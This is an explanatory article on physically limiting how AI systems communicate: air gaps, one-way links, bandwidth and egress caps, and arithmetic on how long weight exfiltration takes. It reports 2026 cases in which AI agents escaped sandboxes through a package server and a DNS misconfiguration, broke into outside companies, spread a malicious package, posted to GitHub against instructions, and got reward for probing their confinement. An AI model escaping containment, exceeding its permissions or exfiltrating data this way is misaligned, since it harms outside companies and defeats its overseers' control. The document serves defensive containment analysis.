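# Physical limits on how AI systems communicate and coordinate

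## What a physical limit on communication is

A physical limit on communication is a limit on what a computer system can send or receive that comes from wiring, hardware or material and holds whatever software runs on the isolated machine. Examples include a missing network cable, an optical fibre that carries light only one way, a link too slow to move a large file in a useful time, and a room whose metal walls weaken radio signals. AI developers have reason to want such limits because outsiders may try to steal a valuable model, and because the model itself may take unauthorised actions on a network. Software restrictions serve the same purposes and usually cost less, so the main reason to use a physical limit is that it still holds if the software fails.

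### How an AI system reaches the outside world

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of learned numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of several specialised chips, because the file is too big for one. A server usually holds several of these chips, and a model often needs several servers. For every word of output, the chips pass intermediate results to each other over short, fast links called the interconnect. Each server also connects to the data centre's internal network, which gives it access to storage, monitoring systems and often other AI systems. A user's question comes in from the internet through a gateway to the internal network, and the answer, typically a few kilobytes of text, goes out the same way.

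If the model works as an agent, meaning that the operator lets it run programs and use other services, machines carry out some of its output as commands. At the end of most paths, a person reads the output and may act on it, such as by running a piece of code or copying a file to a portable drive. People are therefore a communication path too, and disconnecting every cable does not remove that path.

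An operator can cut the system off at any one of these points and leave the others working. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expected advanced AI to run on a cluster of machines inside one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. This arrangement is an air gap, meaning that the cluster has no physical network connection to the outside and data crosses only when people carry it. The machines inside the cluster can still exchange data with each other.

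### Why a missing fibre differs from a rule

Network engineers sort the parts of a network into layers. The lowest, the physical layer, consists of the cable, fibre or radio signal and the hardware that transmits and detects signals. Higher layers handle addresses, routing and access rules, mostly in software.

A firewall is a program that inspects traffic and drops whatever its rules forbid. The machine that runs it is connected to both sides, and only those rules stop it from forwarding everything. Anyone who gains control of that machine, through a bug or a stolen administrator's password, can change the rules, and an accidental misconfiguration has the same effect. A data diode, by contrast, passes data in only one direction because it has no return path. Its core is a single fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Even an attacker who controls every program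 on both sides can't send data back through it unless someone physically installs a light source at the far end and a fibre for the return signal.

So the guarantee now depends on who can enter the room and whether the builders really left the path out, rather than on whether the software is free of bugs. Intermediate cases also matter in practice. A rate limiter in a separate box keeps working even if the AI server is taken over, but if the box runs software that an attacker can reach and rewrite, its limit is only as secure as that software, even if the box is called "hardware".

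Babcock and colleagues searched a public database for known flaws in common sandboxes (restricted computing environments in which an AI system's code runs) and in virtual machines, which divide one computer into several separate ones. Every major product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They also singled out the drivers for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, because these drivers are complicated and must have low-level access to hardware. This evidence is from 2017, and a count of discovered flaws is a rough measure of security, since popular products attract more scrutiny. But later events support the general point, as AI agents escaped from software sandboxes in 2026.

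The same researchers did not think an air gap was enough either. They pointed out that disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect the integrity of the tests researchers run on it, the monitoring tools, or the hardware, which a hostile program could modify to persist. Removing a cable can also leave open covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody built or authorised them for communication. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that signals by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Equipment also unintentionally gives off radio, electrical and other signals, called emanations.

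### Four things to bound, three things to prevent

A physical limit on communication can restrict connectivity, direction, bandwidth, or total volume, so the word "isolated" is too vague to design with. Connectivity is the set of machines and people that a system can reach. Direction is whether data can go out, come in, or both. Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a link can carry. Total volume is the number of bits transferred over the whole period of interest.

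Bandwidth, the rate at which a link can carry data, is easy to confuse with volume, the total amount it carries. A link of one megabit per second is slow by modern standards, but it carries about 3.9 terabytes in a year of continuous use. A slow link therefore caps the total only if someone also limits how long it runs. If only volume is capped, the whole allowance can leave in a burst before anyone has time to react. An egress limit combines the two ideas by capping how much data may leave a system in a given time.

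Which of these bounds is useful depends on what the operator is trying to prevent.

Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. A thief needs all or nearly all of a huge file, while the model's ordinary answers are small. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described limiting the rate of outbound traffic so that a transfer of the weights would show up as unusual bandwidth use, which its security systems could then block. The company expected rate limits to become low enough over time that exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system, would be very difficult to complete before detection. This is weaker than making it impossible for the weights to leave, because it depends on detection. The 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers a stronger measure, a cap on the total data leaving the servers that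 run the model. If the cap were low enough, an attacker could take over those servers completely and still not get the weights out. The post leaves open whether such a cap is feasible for a service with many users.

An egress limit that still permits useful work will not stop a secret as small as a paragraph of text. A password, a cryptographic key or the one sentence that explains a new training method can fit in a few dozen bytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of the know-how behind AI systems, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of it. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, describes these as low-bandwidth channels.

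Unauthorised action and unauthorised coordination between AI systems need not involve theft. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat an AI system as an untrusted insider, someone inside the organisation who may work against it. Such an insider could do harm by sending one short command to another machine. They also point out that the categories overlap in real cases. For example, a misaligned system might recruit an outsider to help it take its own weights.

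| Bound | Loss of weights | Loss of small secrets | Unauthorised action or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Strong | Strong on the network; people remain a path | Strong towards systems out of reach; no help among connected ones |
| Direction (inward only) | Strong | Strong on that link | Blocks outgoing commands; incoming instructions still arrive |
| Bandwidth | Strong if the rate is tiny beside the file | Weak | Weak against a short command; slows exchanges of bulk data |
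| Total volume | Strong if the allowance is well below the size of the weights | Weak unless the allowance is a few bits | Weak unless the allowance is a few bits |

The direction row assumes a link that only admits data. If the link is reversed so that data can only leave, outsiders can no longer send commands in, but the weights can go out. Limiting connectivity is the only bound that does well in every column, but it also removes most of the system's usefulness. The bandwidth and volume rows depend on the weights being far larger than the legitimate output, an advantage that disappears when an operator has to send out data on the same scale as the model.

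### The ceiling on any channel

A sender who faces a slow or noisy link might hope to find an encoding clever enough to get around it. There is a mathematical limit to how far this can go. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, defined a channel as simply the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, and derived its capacity:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$$

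Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the width of the frequency band in hertz, $S$ is the average power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise in the same band, both measured at the receiver. (Engineers also call $B$ "bandwidth", a word that in everyday use refers to bits per second.) Shannon proved that with sufficiently elaborate encoding, a sender can transmit at rate $C$ with as few errors as desired, and that no encoding method allows a higher rate with an arbitrarily low frequency of errors.

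The proof of the second part is geometric. A signal confined to a band of $B$ hertz is fixed by $2B$ measurements per second, so a signal lasting $T$ seconds can be treated as a point in a space of $2BT$ dimensions. Noise moves the point by a distance close to $\sqrt{2BTN}$. Each message therefore occupies a small ball, and the receiver can tell two messages apart only if their balls don't overlap. All the received signals lie within a larger sphere of radius $\sqrt{2BT(S+N)}$. A code determines where the balls are but not their volumes, so the number of distinguishable messages under any code cannot exceed the volume of the large sphere divided by the volume of one ball, which is $(1+S/N)^{BT}$. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and dividing by $T$ gives the formula.

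A line of roughly telephone quality, with a band of 3,000 hertz and a signal with 1,000 times the power of the noise, has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. Sending a hypothetical one-terabyte model over it would take about eight and a half years. If the signal had only a hundredth of the power of the noise, the capacity would fall to about 43 bits per second. Sending the same model would then take nearly 6,000 years, while a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about six seconds.

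As long as any signal reaches the receiver, the capacity is above zero, so noise and shielding can reduce a leak without eliminating it. Shannon's formula also gives a ceiling only for particular values of $B$, $S$ and $N$, which an attacker may be able to change. A stronger transmitter or a receiver closer to the source raises $S$. Shannon described time, bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio as quantities that a sender can trade against each other, so sending for longer can make up for a poor signal. Widening the band also raises capacity, but only up to a limit when the noise is spread evenly over frequencies and the transmitter's power is fixed. That limit is about 1.44 times the capacity at the bandwidth where signal and noise are equally strong.

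The capacity formula assumes white thermal noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies in the band. Shannon showed that, for a given power, this kind of noise reduces capacity the most. If the actual noise is of another kind, a defender who puts its measured power into the formula may underestimate the capacity. A sender can also often compress a file before transmitting it, which leaves $C$ unchanged but reduces the number of bits to send. A defender should therefore compare the capacity with the size of the smallest version of the weights that a thief would find worth having.

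### From boxed oracles to bandwidth caps

The idea of physically confining an AI is older than the systems developers now apply it to. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied a superintelligent "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out the "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. The protocol centered on "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist with two promising cancer treatments, each needing about three years of work, could ask which to develop first. The answer fits in a single bit, and a wrong answer leaves the scientist no worse off than a coin toss would.

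This is a bound on total volume, set so low that it works even against small secrets and manipulation. In slides on the website of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Babcock calls the approach "information-theoretic containment" and argues that a few bits of output leave no room to hide a message or a trick. But few valuable questions have this form, and the people in charge would be under constant pressure to allow slightly longer answers. Yampolskiy thought long-term confinement was unlikely to succeed and hoped the protocol would provide some extra time.

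In 2017, Babcock and colleagues classed the yes-or-no protocol as "heavy containment", along with placing the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. They expected that in a race between developers, anyone who adopted such measures would fall behind. They classed firewalls and sandboxes as "light containment", which they considered convenient enough for researchers to accept but unlikely to hold a superintelligence.

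Developers have since adopted limits that keep the output rich and rely on the size of the weights instead. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a tier of safeguards in its own safety policy, it listed egress bandwidth controls among the measures protecting weights against non-state attackers. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the limit is physical. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND set out in 2024, covers protection against states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes it as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. At this level, hardware enforces the bandwidth cap at the boundary of the weight enclave, the innermost zone, which holds the machines with direct access to the weights. The cap has to hold even when nobody has detected the attack.

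## Choosing how far to disconnect the system

Few AI systems can do useful work without any data from outside. Training a model requires web pages and software, and researchers want to follow the results from their desks. The operator must weigh what the work requires against the harm that could follow if the barrier failed. The table lists five degrees of separation, roughly from weakest to strongest. A proxy is a machine that fetches pages for another machine and can refuse some requests.

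| Separation | What enforces it | What must fail | What work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet access | A proxy or firewall that allows approved destinations | The filter, or an approved site that accepts uploads or passes requests on | Tasks that need unapproved sites |
| Software-enforced offline sandbox | The code and settings that confine each run | The sandbox, one of its settings, or any service it can still use | Live browsing and use of outside services |
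| Network with no route out | Routers and gateways outside the AI machines | A router setting, or any machine connected to both networks | Downloads on demand; access from ordinary office computers |
| One-way or rate-limited link | Hardware at the boundary | The hardware, through physical alteration; a rate cap alone also gives way to enough time | Two-way exchanges (one-way link); large transfers (rate cap) |
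| Full air gap | The absence of any network link | The people who carry data across, or equipment that someone connects by mistake | Remote work, live services and quick updates |

Even strict filtering can leave an AI system a way to send data out, because many useful websites accept uploads as well as serving pages. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later found that some of its AI agents had done this in its research environment in May 2026. The agents could reach the web through an internal service with centrally enforced controls. They came across publicly exposed login tokens for Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, and used them to create a repository there. One agent then set up a relay on the site for sending further requests.

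Offline sandboxes usually have exceptions too. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reports that the environment where ChatGPT runs code blocked general internet requests from users' programs. But package managers, the tools that install software, could fetch packages through internal servers, and a separate function could download files from selected public addresses. Each exception relies on a program that can reach both the sandbox and the outside network, so the isolation depends on that program as well as on the sandbox.

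When a network has no route out, the barrier is in equipment that the AI's machine does not control. Code that escapes its sandbox and takes over the server still has no path to the internet. The weak point is any other machine connected to both the isolated network and an outside one, such as a backup server or an administrator's workstation. Large clusters share storage, software packages and monitoring, so there may be many of these machines, and someone has to find them all.

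The one-way or rate-limited link is the first entry in the table with a physical guarantee, provided that hardware enforces it. Its place in the order depends on the threat, because a network with no route out would block a short command, while a rate limit does little against one. Some industries accept a one-way link instead of an air gap. For example, the US nuclear regulator requires a data diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communications, according to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report on a talk by the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan.

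With a full air gap, people have to carry even security updates, results and logs in or out by hand. Vaughan adds that the gap does not protect a network from an AI system that the operator runs inside it, which is the system an AI developer has to worry about.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each run had its own container, a software partition on a shared machine. The network restrictions were set by configuration, which varied between workloads.

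According to OpenAI, these runs had no direct internet access, but they could use Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages so that the containers didn't have to contact public sites. Artifactory itself could make requests to the internet. Agents in training runs first reached the internet through a flaw in the server on 26 May. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

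Artifactory then failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and stopped giving new runs the shared password that agents had used. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.

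On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got around them through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI had installed to reduce outside contact. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find material that would help with their test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

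An air gap would have prevented this intrusion if Artifactory had been inside it and staff had carried the packages in. It would not have stopped agents from taking over Artifactory, leaving messages for each other on it or attacking other machines in the cluster. A one-way link into the cluster might have prevented the intrusion just as well with less burden. A machine outside could have sent in a chosen set of packages, and a compromised Artifactory could not have sent requests out. However, researchers could not have fetched a package outside that set on demand.

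As Vaughan points out, the July isolation was a software setting on a shared cloud computer. Administrators of a public cloud also set network boundaries in software, so anyone who holds their credentials can change them. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials that let them create new internet-facing entry points in OpenAI's public cloud environment. An operator who wants a physical boundary needs machines whose cabling it can control and inspect.

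After July, OpenAI tightened its network and removed live internet access from its most advanced ("frontier") models during training. The models worked with saved copies of web pages instead. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that on 20 September a model found a way out of this offline environment through a misconfiguration of DNS. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and almost every network needs it. A name server that forwards a query to the internet sends data outside even if every web page is blocked. The model gained only limited access, but it got past a configured barrier that OpenAI had recently strengthened. Behind an air gap, the same misconfiguration would have had no effect because the name server could not have forwarded the query to the internet.

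Simpler failures also happened in tests by outside firms. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI that a misconfigured environment had given OpenAI's models access to the public internet, although the testers had told the models they had none. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to match a real internet domain.

Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek report, attributes them to a testing partner's environment that was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. The earliest cases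 date from April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, so they went unnoticed for months. Two of the companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic. If each case was a single run, a spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company after a similar error in testing. Google confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities, as Karadeglija reported in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

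An air gap would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's, Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's tests, since the models could reach the outside companies only over a network. It would also have made the mistake easier to catch, because anyone can see a cable plugged into a small test machine, including someone who trusts the settings and so would miss a wrong one.

But air gaps are especially awkward for outside testing. When the model stays on the developer's servers and the testers supply the simulated targets, the two companies are connected over the internet. To remove that connection, either the testers would have to work at the developer's site or the developer would have to give them the model's weights, which creates a new opportunity for theft. A possible compromise is a dedicated line between the two sites, with nothing else attached at either end.

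Two smaller cases show how the drawbacks of an air gap depend on the task. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An air gap would have prevented this without affecting the test, which didn't need GitHub. In the second case, OpenAI asked a model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and posted them there. An air gap would have prevented that post, but it would also have blocked the Slack post OpenAI had asked for.

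An air gap would have stopped all of these attacks, since every attack on an outside company needs a connection. The record is more informative about options short of an air gap. Configured separation failed because of an unknown flaw in a supporting service, a wrong DNS setting, and test environments that people wrongly believed were offline. The record does not show how often configured separation held, because companies report escapes but have little reason to report uneventful runs.

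### Offline training at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access, citing the state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep the browsers, coding environments and computer-use tools that their training tasks need, but use them on an "offline world" of indexed and saved web content. They may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, so some tests may still use it.

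The available evidence points to a configured separation. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident describes new protections for its research clusters: network gateways and independent firewalls, virtual machines around high-risk code, and separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster around it. High-risk runs could use only a service that supplies cached web content. Other research runs could also request live pages through that service, with case-by-case approval. A cache that fetches missing pages on request is a form of filtered access, because the request carries data out.

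These controls are stronger than the ones that failed in July. An attacker now has to defeat two layers, and OpenAI designed the outer one so that a compromised run could not change it. But the controls are still settings on connected equipment. The escape of 20 September supports this reading, because a DNS misconfiguration cannot open a path where no physical path exists.

OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October after further work on containment. On 23 October it said that agents assigned to attack the environment had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than saying that no route exists, and it relies partly on detection. The announcement does not describe a separate physical network.

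Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* also describes Anthropic's measure as a restriction on access, which could mean a changed firewall rule or a removed cable, so it remains unclear whether the separation is physical.

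OpenAI plans to keep its policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said how much better they must be. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays a later Axios report, reports that researchers at both companies are still looking for ways to contain unreleased models. The policy also covers models only before release. OpenAI builds many of these models to power agents that browse the web for customers, so a model trained offline will gain access to the live internet when OpenAI releases it.

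Even this partial separation was disruptive. OpenAI says its stricter security standards required substantial engineering work, came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. Immediately after the July incident, it also paused the use of frontier models in research-cluster runs that could execute code.

Cutting the connection creates a further problem if the tasks still need one. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. Unable to finish the task as intended, it tried to get out of the sandbox through Artifactory. OpenAI later found that models probed their surroundings especially often when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned the model a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

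ExploitGym had a related fault. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Hard tasks also kept agents working for longer, so impossibility alone may not have driven them to look for a way out. Still, the figures suggest that an operator who disconnects a system should also either remove the tasks that need a connection or supply the missing material. OpenAI supplies saved web content, but only for pages that someone thought to save. It admits that, at the scale of its training runs, it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

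### The dispute over air gaps

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Within a week, it had 499 signatories. The signatories ask developers and testers to use "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)" in the short term, as quoted by Karadeglija. InfoCom describes disconnection as the initial default under the proposal. For models that stay connected, developers should consider how poorly anyone can predict a model's behaviour when deciding what actions to allow. The signatories also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures.

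The parenthesis in the letter is somewhat ambiguous, because "disconnecting from the internet" could mean either physical disconnection or a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic. Under the firewall reading, OpenAI was already complying when a model got out on 20 September. Physical disconnection fits the letter's call for "high-assurance containment" better, but a standard based on the letter would need to specify which of the two it requires.

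Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres if companies cut those centres off from the internet. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that he also doubted the security benefit would justify this burden for a company that acted alone. Researchers adjust experiments many times a day, and a failed run can leave very expensive chips idle until someone reaches the building.

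Supporters of air gaps have a good answer to part of this, which is that the isolated network can extend beyond the data centre. Vaughan recommends private lines between critical sites, of the kind that banks once used, and a developer could run such a line to a secured room in its own office. Researchers could then work from the office instead of travelling to the data centre. However, no computer in that room could also connect to the internet, and the company would have to control what people carried in and out. Both restrictions would get harder to enforce as more people used the room.

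Adler's point about acting alone is an argument for a common rule. If every leading developer had to accept the same delay, none would lose ground to the others. This is the purpose of the standards body in the letter. This reply to Adler depends on how likely such a rule is, and a developer outside the agreement would still gain from ignoring it.

In September, before the policy changed, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer posted that putting the model in a sandbox is much harder than outsiders think. The engineer wrote that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments in which models train.

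That description supports both sides, because it explains why a full air gap would disrupt so much work and why configured separation tends to decay. Any of those changes could open a path. OpenAI warns that accidental gaps in the separation often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. This is much less likely when the cable is missing, because an ordinary software change cannot replace it.

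Another objection is that isolating a system limits what researchers can learn from it. They test models because the models may behave unpredictably, and a test is informative only if it resembles real use. The French article *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet ?*, which draws on reporting by *The Verge*, presents the loss of realism as a trade-off rather than a technical obstacle. Tests in a sealed sandbox cannot show how an agent would treat live servers, real login systems or other companies' agents. An agent can read a saved web page, but a task such as booking a flight needs a working imitation of the airline's site, and someone has to build one for each kind of task.

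The best reply is that developers can get much of the realism without the connection. OpenAI's judgement that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet is some evidence for this, because the company itself loses out if it is wrong. But the policy is new, and nobody has shown publicly how models trained this way compare with models trained with live web access. The realism argument is even weaker for tests of hacking ability, because any real company the agent attacked would be harmed for the sake of realistic data.

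Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk from AI. Several security researchers agree about the cause. In AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the sandboxes "extremely lax" and said the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence.

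Much of the record supports them. Many runs shared one password, staff let a test continue after an alert, and several test environments were connected by mistake. The letter's signatories agree with much of this, and describe the breaches as failures of basic security practice that safer test environments could have prevented. They differ from LeCun mainly in also seeing a problem with how the models behave. That difference matters little when choosing how far to separate the system, because a barrier has to hold whether an agent is pursuing its own goals or a badly designed reward.

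The more important question is whether better engineering of configured controls would be enough. Two failures suggest it might not be. OpenAI repaired Artifactory in July with full attention on the problem, but the repair lasted less than two days. The offline training environment it built after the largest of these incidents also failed. A defender of LeCun's view can answer that the July repair was hasty, that a DNS misconfiguration is again an ordinary mistake, and that the controls in place since 1 October need more time before they can be judged. Both positions fit the evidence so far. But if the controls fail, the harm falls largely on outside companies that never agreed to take part in a test, which is a reason to prefer the stronger barrier where it is affordable.

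The letter and Adler's account are only partly comparable on how far to disconnect, because Adler was describing whole data centres, while the letter covers models that can find and exploit software flaws. If only a few specialised models fitted that description, a developer could isolate one small cluster without affecting most of its researchers. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, is a general model that OpenAI also sells to customers. A rule for cyber-capable models may therefore cover most of the work at a frontier developer, in which case the drawbacks Adler described would apply in full.

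A developer could instead air-gap only the tests that ask a model with its safeguards off to attack something. Isolating these runs is easiest to justify because the model is already trying to break into systems and its targets are simulated. However, the agents that first got out through Artifactory in May and the model that escaped in September were in training, so this gap would not have covered them. For training, where a full gap has the greatest drawbacks, the realistic physical option is a link that brings in packages and saved web pages and lets only a small amount of data out. The operator then has to work out how small that amount can be.

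## Working out how much data may leave

The allowance depends mainly on how large the weights are compared with the model's useful output. A 500-word page of English takes up about 3 kilobytes as plain text. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte (TB) or more, and 2 TB would hold about 670 million such pages. An operator can therefore look for a limit that leaves ample room for ordinary answers but would make sending out a copy of the weights take months.

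### From upload limits to Anthropic's controls

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based his 2024 proposal for upload limits on this asymmetry. Whether a cap on total output can stay below the size of the model's weights (its learned numbers) depends on how much text the model produces over its lifetime, and Greenblatt argued from economics that the amount might be manageable. A developer that expected its best model to generate vastly more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training, so he expected lifetime output to be at most 10 to 100 times the training text. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, so he thought the number of generated tokens might be roughly similar to the number of weights. But at the upper end of his range, the model would generate 2,000 tokens per weight, so the proposal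 relies on compressing the text heavily before it leaves.

Greenblatt gave the example of a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would total about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. He guessed a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting output would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

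He later found the idea somewhat less compelling, because developers had moved towards smaller models. Recent outside estimates put frontier models at 1 to 10 TB, so the 10 TB of books would be at least as large as the weights. However, models now do much of their reasoning in text that users don't need to see, and this text can stay inside.

Anthropic's egress controls, which rely on detection, are a weaker version of the idea. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new security measures, most of which follow established practice. Their first benefit was indirect, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could set any limit, and this helped them detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped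 networks, and that the egress controls were a step towards this.

The announcement excludes state hackers who specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. It also gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

### How long the weights take to leave

Let $S$ be the size of the weights, $k$ the factor by which an intruder can compress them, $L$ the amount of data that the cap allows out per day, and $f$ the share of that amount that the intruder can use unnoticed. The time needed to remove the weights is then

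$$T = \frac{S}{k f L}$$

Suppose a 2 TB model has a cap of 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, with $k = 10$ and $f = 0.1$. Compression reduces the weights to 200 GB and the intruder can send 10 GB a day, so the theft takes 20 days.

The result depends heavily on $k$. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could achieve factors of 16 to 100 with minimal trade-offs, although its main measurements come from small models. With $k = 100$, the 20 days shrink to 2. These factors assume that the original file uses 16 bits for each learned number. An operator who takes $S$ from a copy that uses 8 bits should halve $k$ to avoid counting the same saving twice.

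The share $f$ is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the monitoring works. An intruder who sends too much will either raise the total or crowd out customers' answers, and staff may notice. But if the intruder also controls the monitoring, or no longer cares about being discovered, $f$ rises to 1 and the 20 days in the first example again fall to 2. It makes sense to calculate $T$ twice, once for a hidden theft and once for an open one.

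How large $T$ should be depends on what must happen before the theft finishes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before any person can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. A cap that only lengthens a theft from hours to weeks is useful if staff detect it and respond within those weeks. If monitoring had a 5% chance of catching the intruder each day, a 2-day theft would escape detection about 90% of the time, a 20-day theft about 36% of the time, and a 200-day theft less than once in 25,000 attempts.

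That calculation assumes an independent chance of detection each day, which favours the defender. A monitor that doesn't detect a method on the first day may not detect it on the last day either. The earliest break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 went unnoticed for months, so 20 days may not be enough. The safest approach is to assume $f = 1$ and choose a cap low enough that $T$ exceeds the useful life of the model, so that the guarantee doesn't rely on detection.

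A very slow line comes much closer to this. At 9,600 bits per second, the speed of an old telephone modem, it carries about 104 megabytes a day. An intruder using the whole line would need about 53 years to send 2 TB uncompressed, and 5.3 years with $k = 10$. With $k = 100$, the transfer would take a little over six months, which might still be within the model's useful life. But a 32-byte cryptographic key would take less than 0.03 seconds to send.

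An egress limit therefore protects the weights and other very large files for a time that the operator can calculate, but small secrets and short commands still get through. It doesn't stop a customer from training a rival model on the model's answers, which arrive through the permitted channel. It also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, which Greenblatt considered less bad than losing the weights but still potentially a huge problem.

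A cap on outgoing data can fail to protect even the weights, because an encryption key is small enough to get out under it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that developers keep encrypted backups of the weights, often on other servers. An attacker who has already copied a backup needs only the key, so the cap around the main servers makes almost no difference. The remedy is to guard every copy of the weights as strictly as the main one and to keep the keys in protected hardware.

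The size advantage also disappears when the valuable part of a model is a small add-on to a public one. By Rinberg's rough count, about 20 AI safety researchers together received around 5 GB of model output a week. At that rate, output could carry out a private add-on of 10 to 200 MB in 20 minutes to 7 hours.

An operator can also choose the time first and solve the formula for the cap. To keep a 2 TB model safe for a year with $k = 100$ and $f = 1$, the cap would have to be about 55 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the cap would serve roughly 1,800 people, or about ten times as many if $k$ were 10. That would be enough for a company's internal research tool but not for a public service with millions of users.

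### When a day's text is as large as the model

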